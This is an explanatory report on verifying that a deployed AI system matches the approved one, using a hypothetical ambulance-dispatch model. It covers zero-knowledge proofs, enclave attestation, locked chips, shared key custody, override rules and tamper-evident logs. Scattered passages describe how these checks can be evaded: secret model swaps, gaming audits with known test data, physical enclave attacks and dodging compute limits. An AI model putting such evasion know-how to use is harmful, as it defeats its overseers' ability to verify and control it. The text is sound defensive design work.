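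That cost grew quickly because the Pentagon had powers that ordinary customers lack. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. After the designation, the company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A $250 million penalty for dropping the restrictions would have exceeded the value of the original agreement, but not losses on that scale. A developer that expects to keep a rule against a government's wishes has to allow for retaliation as well as lost sales.

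### Google's withdrawn pledge

Google withdrew a similar commitment much more easily. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

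The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Later that year Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But on 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In the revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

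Employees and human rights groups criticised the change, but none of them had a contract to enforce or a right to be consulted. Google had made its pledge to the public at large, so it could withdraw it without anyone's agreement. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to ask Anthropic to change its terms, so Anthropic could refuse and the public could hear the argument.

Google could have given somebody a similar right, for example by writing the weapons rule into its employees' contracts or promising a charity a year's notice of any change. It may have had sincere reasons for changing course, and a company should be able to reconsider a rule after seven years, but a notice period would have let employees and customers respond before the old rule lapsed. The companies' characters also explain little of the difference between the two cases, since Anthropic has revised its own safety framework several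 times without needing any customer's agreement.

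## Checking that the running system is the one that was approved

Suppose version 7 of the dispatch software passes its June test with eight misses, and the hospital doctor signs the result. In August, the rankings on the dispatchers' screens come from a server that only the company can inspect. The screens accept only rankings that carry the doctor's signature, but the server could attach version 7's signature to rankings from version 8, and nobody can tell which version produced a list of ranked calls by looking at it.

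The running system may differ from the approved one by accident, such as when an engineer restores the wrong backup after a crash, or because the change saves money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company selling access to a language model can cut its costs unnoticed. It can switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) less precisely, skip some of the calculation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If the company does this only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the answers alone.

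A signed receipt for each answer would not help much, because it is what Song calls "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A better check is to give the doctor a confidential copy of version 7 to rerun a few calls each week. This takes little compute, and the ambulance service may find it good enough. But many developers will not let an outsider hold their weights, so they need a way to prove which model they ran without handing it over.

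### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Luck and colleagues describe how developers can combine such proofs with a commitment to the weights. For the dispatch company, it would work like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment to version 7, made by hashing its weights together with a random string.
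2. The company proves that the committed weights produced the test answers. The doctor checks the result and signs the commitment.
3. When a call comes in, the company's server calculates an urgency score. It also produces a proof that the company knows weights which match the signed commitment and give this score for this transcript.
4. The ambulance service's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the transcript and the score.

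An honest company can always produce a valid proof, and a company that used other weights has a negligible chance of producing one.

A toy example shows how anyone can check a calculation on hidden numbers. It uses powers instead of a hash to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the model has only two weights, 2 and 3. It multiplies each by one feature of the call and adds the results. The company picks a random number for each weight, 4 for the first and 5 for the second. To commit to a weight, it raises 2 to the power of the weight and 3 to the power of the random number, multiplies the two, and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. The company publishes the resulting commitments, 2 and 12.

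A call arrives with features 1 and 2, so its score is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The company announces this score and combines its random numbers in the same way, which gives 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 14. The service combines the two commitments as 2¹ × 12² = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2⁸ × 3¹⁴, which also leaves 12, so the score matches the committed weights. The service still does not know the weights, since 4 and 2 would also have given a score of 8.

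With numbers this small, the company could easily cheat. Anyone who saw the scores from two calls with different features could also usually work out the weights. Real proofs use much larger numbers and have to cover billions of weights and many steps more complicated than adding and multiplying.

The commitment has to cover everything that affects the answer. A language model with the same weights can behave differently if the company changes its hidden instructions, so Song's design also commits to those instructions and to the rule for choosing each word. The dispatch company would have to include its speech-to-text software, because otherwise the proof could be valid even if the model had been given a bad transcript.

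### What a proof costs

In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model gave an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

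| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU with 24 processor cores |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

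A chatbot company with millions of users could not afford 72 times as many GPUs, but the dispatch company probably could. If the ambulance service takes 1,000 calls a day and each needs about 1,000 tokens, one GPU could prove a day's rankings in under three hours, and an ordinary computer could check the proofs in about six hours.

The delay is a bigger problem, because generating and checking the proof for one call would take about half a minute, too long to leave an emergency call unranked. The screen would have to show the ranking before the proof was checked, so the proof would expose a swapped model only after it had started ranking calls.

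The service does not need a proof for every call if it checks afterwards. It could pick ten calls at random each day, after receiving the rankings, and ask for proofs of those. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for a fifth of all calls, it would pass the first day's check about 11% of the time, and a full week of checks less than one time in a million.

Proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with seven billion weights. But comparisons between systems are rough because the systems run on different hardware and prove different things. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that proving with zkLLM, another system, took 249 to 341 times as long as running the model normally on the same machine. *Sable* (2026) notes that FlashProve works on only 1,024 tokens of context, where one of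 the more computationally demanding parts of a language model is still small.

Some designs save time by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the record of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation. The faster method reveals only the values along a path through the network, together with the weights on that path, to the checker.

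Song's design keeps the weights hidden and checks random pieces of the calculation. If half the work is wrong, each piece has an even chance of exposing it, so checking ten pieces would miss it about once in 1,000 tries. Song uses 105 pieces for each of three kinds of check, because a cheat could keep retrying in private until the random choice missed the bad work. Even so, the default settings let a company skip just under half of the work on every answer. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth of the work requires about 6.6 times as much checking.

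FlashProve has another weakness, which Song's design is meant to fix. Servers normally run models with rounded decimals, but FlashProve's proofs cover a version that uses whole numbers. The two versions can give different answers when a result is close to a boundary, and an honest company then has no valid proof for the answer it gave. In the dispatch system, this could happen when a call's score is very close to the line between two urgency bands. The rules would have to allow for a few missing proofs, and a dishonest company could exploit that allowance.

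The checking software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the two checkers gave the same result on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

### Letting the chip vouch for the software

Secure hardware is a cheaper option. Many modern processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypt its memory so that the server's owner cannot read or change it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about what is running inside.

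1. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. The resulting values are called a measurement.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the new public key with a secret key that nobody can extract by normal means. The manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. A checker, such as the ambulance service's computer, verifies the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
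5. The company encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can unlock them. The enclave hashes the weights and refuses to run them if the hash is not the approved one.

The measurement is useful only if someone knows what the approved software does. If the company publishes its code, an outsider can build the same software and confirm that it gives the same measurement. The company can still keep the weights secret.

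*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses attestation for both the test and the later use of a model. In an optional first stage, an enclave shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely, and attests that the small version came from the large one. The developer and the auditor then each send encrypted material to a new enclave, which runs the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The enclave publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test. Users then send questions to an enclave that runs the audited model, and each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the score. The same record could later show a court which version had ranked a particular call.

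The team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a shrunken version of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
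| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one, and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that matches the cost of the unprotected processor relative to the GPU. Most of the 48-fold gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

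The table also shows a risk in the optional first stage. A developer could audit the small model and then deploy the large one, with an attestation that the small model came from the large one. The attestation would be accurate, but it would not show that the two behave alike. Here the large model knew more and produced slightly more toxic text. The dispatch company should test the same version that it runs.

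Attestation replaces trust in the company with trust in the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and its security engineering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of chip, so that each party can choose which make to trust. But each additional make that handles the model adds another way for the model to leak.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current secure chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to protect against such attacks. The dispatch company has this access because it runs the software on its own premises, and it is also the party that the chip is supposed to check. The ambulance service could insist on servers in a data centre that the company's staff cannot enter, but it would then have to trust the data centre's operator.

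### Chips that hold their owners to a rule

An attestation shows the service what is running today, but the company can load something else tomorrow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip that could prevent this. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which is mainly about helping rival states trust each other's promises on AI.

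In one proposed design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processors could keep signed records of each job and combine them into a short claim, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train. If the recorded jobs account for a data centre's full capacity, its owner could also show that no secret training run took place there.

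The processor could also enforce rules. Governments might impose some of these, but Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", which owners choose. An owner places a rule on its own chips for a fixed term and cannot remove it early, and the chips can prove to others that the rule is in force. With most of the devices described so far, a company can still break its promise and accept a penalty, but here the chip would block the forbidden act.

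Two rival developers could use this to limit the size of their training runs, with each locking its chips on condition that the other does the same. Neither would want to go first. Petrie and colleagues think it would be hard to build the condition into the chips, so they suggest that the developers take turns locking small batches. If each developer has 10,000 chips and they lock 1,000 at a time, the first to move risks only 1,000 chips before finding out whether the other will follow. Both could also agree to renew each lock some months before it expires, so that if one side didn't renew, the other would have time to respond.

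A lock that nobody can open also prevents repairs. If the dispatch company locked its chips to version 7 for a year and then found a serious fault in August, it could not install a fix. A rule that allows any version the doctor has signed would avoid this, but it would give whoever holds the doctor's key a great deal of power. The guarantee processor will also need security fixes, but anyone who can force an update onto it might use one to remove the owner's commitment.

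Much of this does not exist yet. In April 2025, the parts were at very different stages.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypted memory and attestation on processors and single GPUs | On sale |
| Tests that hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer | Prototypes |
| Guarantee processor | Design, which could build on existing open-source security chips |
| Enclosure that wipes its keys when opened | Design, with seals and cameras as a possible early substitute |
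| Binding commitments | Rough sketch |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but they expect that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. They are less sure that every mechanism they sketch would work in practice.

Even a finished chip would control only the work that runs on it. The dispatch software is small enough for an ordinary server, so the company could lock its special chips to version 7 and run version 8 elsewhere. To prevent this, the ambulance service's screens would have to reject any ranking that lacks an attestation from a locked chip. Frontier models are harder to move to other hardware because they need so much computing power, but a developer might still evade a size limit by training several smaller models and joining them together. Neither the chip nor the dispatch software can detect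 why someone wants a result.

### When the approved model is a bad one

Proofs and attestations show which model is running, but not whether it works well. If version 7, the approved model, ranks callers with strong accents too low, a valid proof for each call shows only that version 7 produced the ranking.

The approval itself may be worth little. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can build a model that passes the test and then fails on fresh cases. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. Most of their experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, though early tests on neural networks gave similar results.

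Under the proposed remedy, the auditor waits until the developer has committed to the model, then draws test data at random from the kind of cases the model will face. The developer then proves, in zero knowledge, how the committed model performs on that data.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how much data this takes. The auditor draws n cases and accepts the model if its error rate on them is at most t + δ, where t is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is a margin. The chance of rejecting a model whose true error rate is t or lower is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), as is the chance of accepting one whose true rate is above t + 2δ. With 40,000 cases and a margin of one percentage point, both chances are below one in 1,000.

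For the dispatch company's 2% limit, the auditor would accept a miss rate of up to 3% on the sample and could then be confident that the true rate was no higher than 4%. But only a tenth of the company's recorded calls are life-threatening, so finding 40,000 life-threatening calls would take 400,000 recordings, which is more calls than the ambulance service receives in a year.

The formula must hold for any error rate, and it is very conservative when errors are rare. With 500 freshly drawn life-threatening calls and the company's existing limit of ten misses, a version that misses 5% of such calls would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. The company's test is therefore large enough to catch a seriously bad version, if the auditor draws the calls after the company commits.

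The auditor also needs new calls each time, so the doctor cannot reuse June's calls in October. The guarantee covers only calls like those in the archive. If a new disease arrives in the autumn and callers describe symptoms missing from the archive, version 7 could miss many of them even though every proof and attestation remains valid.

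## Keys: who can release, override or shut down the system

If a new disease makes version 7 miss calls in the autumn, whoever holds the keys will have to replace it or switch it off, because the dispatchers' screens accept only versions with the right signatures. The keyholders could also release a version that failed its test. The company has promised that several people must approve any change, but that protects callers only if those people can refuse and nobody can act without them.

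### What each key can do

A deployed AI system has several keys, and each gives its holder a different power.

| Key | What its holder can do | What a thief could do to the dispatch system |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decryption | Unlock the stored model | Copy version 7 and run it elsewhere, free of the use rule and the logging |
| Release signing | Mark a version as approved | Put a failing version on the screens |
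| Configuration | Change settings without changing the model | Move the line between urgency bands |
| Emergency override | Set a rule aside in a particular case | Stop the rankings on a busy night, or install an untested "fix" |
| Log signing | Sign summaries of the system's records | Give a false record a valid signature |

The chip manufacturer's attestation key matters too, but the company does not hold it.

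The configuration key is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer raises the minimum score for the top urgency band from 80 to 85 because too many calls are landing in it. The weights and their hash stay the same, but the number of misses on the fixed test might rise from eight to fourteen. The doctor's signature should therefore cover the settings as well as the model.

The company can cancel a stolen signing key by setting the screens to reject it. Cancelling a stolen decryption key is much less useful, because a thief who has already unlocked the weights can keep using that copy without the key. The company should give the release and log keys to different people, since someone with both could release a failing version and sign a record that hides the failure.

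### Sharing control of a key

Many organisations keep important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates a key and never releases it. Staff send the device a hash and get a signature back. An employee can't copy the key but can still use the device to sign the wrong file. If the organisation has only one device and it breaks, the key is lost.

Software in front of the device can require a second employee to approve each request. This is cheap and catches many mistakes, but the software's administrator may be able to switch the requirement off. Alternatively, three people can each hold a key, and the screens can be set to accept a version once two of them have signed it.

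Counting signatures does not work so neatly for decryption, where a single key unlocks the weights. The company can split that key with a threshold scheme, in which any k of n people can act together but a smaller group cannot. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the best-known method in 1979. For a two-of-three scheme, it hides the secret on a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point does not. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. Take the prime 17 and the secret 11:

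1. The company picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line 11 + 5x.
2. Custodian 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 16. Custodian 2 receives the value at x = 2, which is 21 and leaves a remainder of 4. Custodian 3 receives the value at x = 3, which is 26 and leaves 9.
3. The company destroys its own copies of the secret, the slope and the shares.
4. To recover the secret, custodians 1 and 2 double the first share and subtract the second. This gives 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which leaves 11.

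Custodians 2 and 3 can also recover 11. Their shares differ by 5, so the slope is 5. Going back two steps from custodian 2's share of 4 gives 4 − 10 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11.

Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 16 fits all 17 possible secrets equally well. For example, it fits a secret of 11 with a slope of 5 and a secret of 12 with a slope of 4. Real schemes use far larger primes. If three people must act together, the company uses a parabola instead of a line.

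When a custodian leaves, the company can gather two shares and draw a new line through the same secret, 11. A slope of 3 gives new shares of 14, 0 and 3. If the departed custodian 1 then combines the old share of 16 with custodian 2's new share of 0, the result is 32, which leaves 15 after division by 17 instead of 11. The new line shuts out the departed custodian only if the remaining custodians have destroyed their old shares.

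Whoever runs the computer on which the shares meet can copy the whole secret. For signatures, the custodians can avoid this by each doing part of the calculation. In the earlier toy version of RSA, the private key was 7 and the signature on a hash of 2 was 29. Suppose the doctor holds 3 and the company holds 4, which add up to 7. The doctor calculates 2³ = 8 and the company calculates 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the two gives 128, which leaves 29 after division by 33. That is the same signature, and nobody has put the key together. (Real schemes use large random shares, so that neither part gives the key away.)

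### Losing keys and misusing them

Requiring more people to act together makes misuse harder and lockouts more likely. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of giving in to coercion, all independently.

If each of three custodians independently has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 5% chance of being coerced into misusing it, a three-of-three scheme has a 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, chance of a lockout, because losing any one key is enough. Misuse requires all three custodians to be coerced, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. In a two-of-three scheme, a lockout requires at least two lost keys, which lowers its chance to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. But misuse then requires only two coerced custodians, which raises its chance to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%.

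| Scheme | Chance of a lockout | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| Three of four | 0.23% | 0.048% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Requiring two of three custodians to agree, instead of all three, makes a lockout about 50 times less likely and misuse 58 times more likely. Adding custodians eases the trade-off, but someone has to find and train them.

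The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 leadership election on Helios, an open-source voting system that keeps ballots encrypted until trustees decrypt the result together. The association used a three-of-three scheme, which required all three trustees to take part, so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key. The association could not decrypt the result and cancelled the vote. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

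The election page, IACR (2025), lists a second vote from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee resigned, and the association switched to a two-of-three scheme with clearer written procedures. A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether two trustees could now collude, which they could. Another reader proposed three of five. Either that or three of four would have kept the old protection against two colluding trustees while tolerating at least one lost key.

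The mistake delayed the association by about a month, and it could ask people to vote again. A developer that lost the only key to its weights might have to repeat months of training. Developers should have at least one more custodian than the scheme needs, and they should rehearse recovery regularly, because a custodian may not notice that a key is missing until someone asks for it.

### Custodians who share an employer

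The percentages in the table assume that custodians fail independently of one another. This is rarely true of three employees of the same company, who answer to the same chief executive, may own shares in the company, and probably use laptops managed by the same IT department. If there is a 1% chance that the chief executive orders all three to sign and they obey, the chance of misuse under three-of-three rises from 0.0125% to about 1%. Adding a fourth or fifth employee who would also obey would not lower it.

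The dispatch company could instead give one key each to its release manager, the ambulance service and the hospital doctor. But if the company wants to release a failing version, it already has one signature. Under a two-of-three rule, it needs only the service or the doctor to give in, and the chance of that is 9.75% on the same assumptions. If the service is short of staff and also wants the new version, it and the company can release it without the doctor's agreement.

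The screens should therefore require signatures from the doctor and one other person. That makes the doctor a single point of failure, so the hospital needs a second doctor who can sign instead, even though the company then has two people it could pressure.

Frontier developers have a similar problem with access to their weights. In *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, Anthropic argued for "multi-party authorization". Under this design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic wrote that even young labs without large resources could do this.

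By May 2025 Anthropic had built such a system for its own weights. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store weights, to try to ensure that someone would notice before a whole model could be copied. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than a day to copy.

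These controls make it harder to steal a model by taking over one employee's account. They offer less assurance against employees who work together. Anthropic's standard at the time excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers everyone who is entitled to use the two-person procedure, so Anthropic was not promising to stop two such colleagues who agreed to steal a model. The company also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining tasks. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that the company meets even this narrower standard. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.)

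### Knowing what a signature approves

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three people to approve transfers from one of its main wallets, but thieves emptied that wallet on 21 February 2025. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the loss at $1.46 billion. Bybit said that day that staff had been making a routine transfer between wallets and that the attack had "masked the signing interface" (Bybit, 2025).

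Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), researchers at the security firm NCC Group, reconstructed the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. They explain that the attackers broke into the computer of a developer who worked on Safe{Wallet}, the wallet software that Bybit used. The attackers then altered the web page on which people approve transfers, but only for Bybit. The researchers infer that the page showed the signers the transfer they expected. The request that reached their signing devices instead handed control of the wallet to the attackers.

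The signers might have spotted the difference on their own devices. Rivas and colleagues criticise them for trusting the page without checking carefully, but also show that checking would have been hard. The genuine and false requests looked similar and were in a format that is hard to read, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request of the same unusual type in January. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that the signers could not see what they were signing. This seems the fairer description, since a procedure that relies on someone noticing an odd string of characters during a routine task will eventually fail.

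The thieves did not need to steal a key or coerce anyone. Requiring ten signers instead of three would probably have made little difference, since all ten would have seen the same false page. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that allows only the kinds of transfer the exchange needs, so that signing devices can display each one in readable terms. They also suggest an internal service that checks every request against fixed rules.

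The hospital doctor runs the same risk if the company supplies the approval screen. The screen could show "Approve version 7" while the doctor's device signs the hash of version 8. The doctor should hash the tested file on a computer that the company does not control, and use a signing device that shows the hash before signing it. Comparing two 64-character hashes by eye is tedious, so the hospital could also set the device to sign only hashes that the hospital recorded after the file passed testing.

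### Retiring and cancelling keys

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They had stolen a signing key from Microsoft and used it to forge login tokens, the signed files that a server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the hackers reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

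Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped entirely after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for government and business email too.

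Nine months after discovering the break-in, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion into its network but had no specific evidence. If it was right, the hackers may have had a working key for about two years. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old ones.

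The board recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for instance every month, storing them in isolated systems such as hardware security modules, and recording every access to a key. It also suggested separate keys for separate customers, so that one theft exposes fewer accounts. Monthly replacement would have forced the hackers to steal a new key every few weeks to keep reading email, though it would not have prevented the original theft. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, which appears to have worked, since the hackers almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same accounts.

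The dispatch company needs a way to cancel the doctor's key without causing an outage. If someone steals the key in August, the screens must reject any new signature made with it. But rejecting all the doctor's signatures would also switch off version 7, which the doctor approved in June. If an outside party timestamps each signature, the screens can keep accepting those made before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, as in Microsoft's case, the doctor has to check version 7 again and sign it with a new key.

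The screens also have to receive the cancellation. If they download a list of cancelled keys every hour, an attacker could try to block the download and keep using the stolen key. The company can set the screens to reject new versions when their list is more than a day old, while the version already in use continues to run.

### Emergency overrides

Microsoft's pause in replacing keys worked much like an emergency override with no end date. Pausing a process that had contributed to an outage was understandable, but nothing required anyone to restart it or review whether the pause was still justified.

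An override should exist if following the rule could cause serious harm before the normal procedure can finish. Suppose it takes five days to test a new version, and on a Friday evening version 7 starts ranking every call about chest pain near the bottom of the queue. Waiting until Wednesday could cost lives. The company should state in writing, in advance, that an impatient customer or a rival's product launch does not count as an emergency.

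Stopping a system is usually less dangerous than installing untested software, so it should need fewer people. The company, the ambulance service and the hospital doctor could divide the powers like this:

| Action | Who can order it | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the rankings and let dispatchers set the order | Any one of the three | At once | When the doctor and one other agree to restart |
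| Return to an earlier approved version | Any two | At once | After seven days, unless the doctor renews it |
| Install a fix that has passed only a short test | The doctor and one other | Two hours after public notice | After 72 hours |
| Release a version that failed the full test | Nobody | Never | Not applicable |

If any one of three people can stop the system, the ability to stop it is lost only if all three lose their keys. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of that is 0.0008%. But there is a 14.3% chance that somebody could coerce at least one of them into stopping it needlessly. The service can accept that risk only if its dispatchers can manage safely without the rankings, so they need regular practice at working without them. If a system cannot be safely switched off, the operator needs a tested fallback before it gives anyone a stop key.

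The people who hold override keys should be able to see the harm and should not profit from a false alarm. The company's engineers will probably understand the fault best, but the company gains from releasing software early, so they should not be able to install a fix on their own. The ambulance service is likely to notice the problem first. The doctor has the least to gain either way but may be asleep when needed, which is another reason for the hospital to appoint two doctors.

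The two hours' notice before installing a fix gives others time to object. The second doctor or the patients' charity could point out that the supposed emergency is a sales deadline, and the rules could let either of them block the fix. The delay is tolerable because the other two actions take effect at once, so dispatchers can stop relying on version 7 while people argue about its replacement.

Publication of overrides should be automatic, because a company that has to publish each notice as a separate step can skip it when abusing the override. The screens could accept an override only after a public log has recorded who ordered it, when and why. If the reason is a security flaw that attackers could exploit, the log entry can contain a hash of the details and a date for revealing them.

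Expiry and publication also reduce the penalty needed to deter abuse. Suppose a company falsely labels a failing version an urgent fix and earns $200,000 a week from it. If the override lapses after 72 hours, the company gains about $86,000. The penalty must exceed roughly $286,000 if the chance of being caught is 0.3, but only slightly more than $86,000 if publication makes detection almost certain.

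A public notice shows that someone used the override, but readers still have to judge whether the emergency was real. The doctor could compare the stated reason with recordings of that night's calls and publish a finding within a week. The company might also declare a new emergency every three days to keep the same untested version running. The screens could prevent this by blocking a second override for the same version until it has passed the full test.

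## Tamper-evident audit logs

A doctor who reviews an emergency override needs an accurate record of that night's calls. The company has promised to log every decision the system makes, but an ordinary log is a file on the company's server that the company can edit. If version 7 gave a cardiac arrest an urgency score of 30 on Friday night, an engineer could change the 30 to 90 on Saturday, and nothing in the file would show the change.

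A company can always alter the files on its own computers. If it keeps a tamper-evident log, anyone who saved an earlier summary of the log can find out whether the company has since changed or removed an entry.

### From a plain file to a tree of hashes

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain. To add an entry, the company joins it to the previous link and hashes the result to get the next link. Kao writes this as ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ evⱼ), where ℓⱼ is link j, evⱼ is entry j, H is the hash function and the double bar joins two texts. If the engineer changes entry 500,000, its link changes, and so does every link after it.

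But the engineer can recalculate all the later links in about a second. The change can then be detected only if someone outside the company kept one of the old links from entry 500,000 or later.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a defence against intruders. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to calculate a check value for each entry, then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only the next key and cannot work backwards, so any attempt to rewrite the first 5,000 entries will fail the trusted machine's checks. Schneier and Kelsey were clear about the limits. After the break-in, the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, which takes something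 like a paper printout. (They mention that Cliff Stoll, who was tracking a hacker, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.)

This scheme assumes that the machine can be trusted until someone takes control of it. But the dispatch company controls its machine from the beginning and could keep a copy of the starting key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes the harder assumption that the party writing and signing the log can't be trusted.

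They also wanted cheaper checks. To connect an old entry to the latest link of a hash chain, a checker has to work through everything in between. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is present might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Crosby and Wallach did it with 3 KB, using a version of the Merkle tree. With eight entries, the tree works like this:

1. The company hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
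2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two hashes, and once more to get one, called the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company sends the ambulance service an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The service hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. To fake a proof for an entry that is not in the log, the company would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

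Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. At 1,000 calls a day, a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) decisions would cover nearly three years. An inclusion proof for any one of them takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, so the service could check a full day's calls with 640 kilobytes of proofs.

The root also serves as the summary. Every hour, say, the company publishes the root, the number of entries and the time, and signs all three with the log key. It has to guard this key as carefully as its other keys. If the company cheats and a summary contradicts its log, the signature prevents it from denying that it published the summary.

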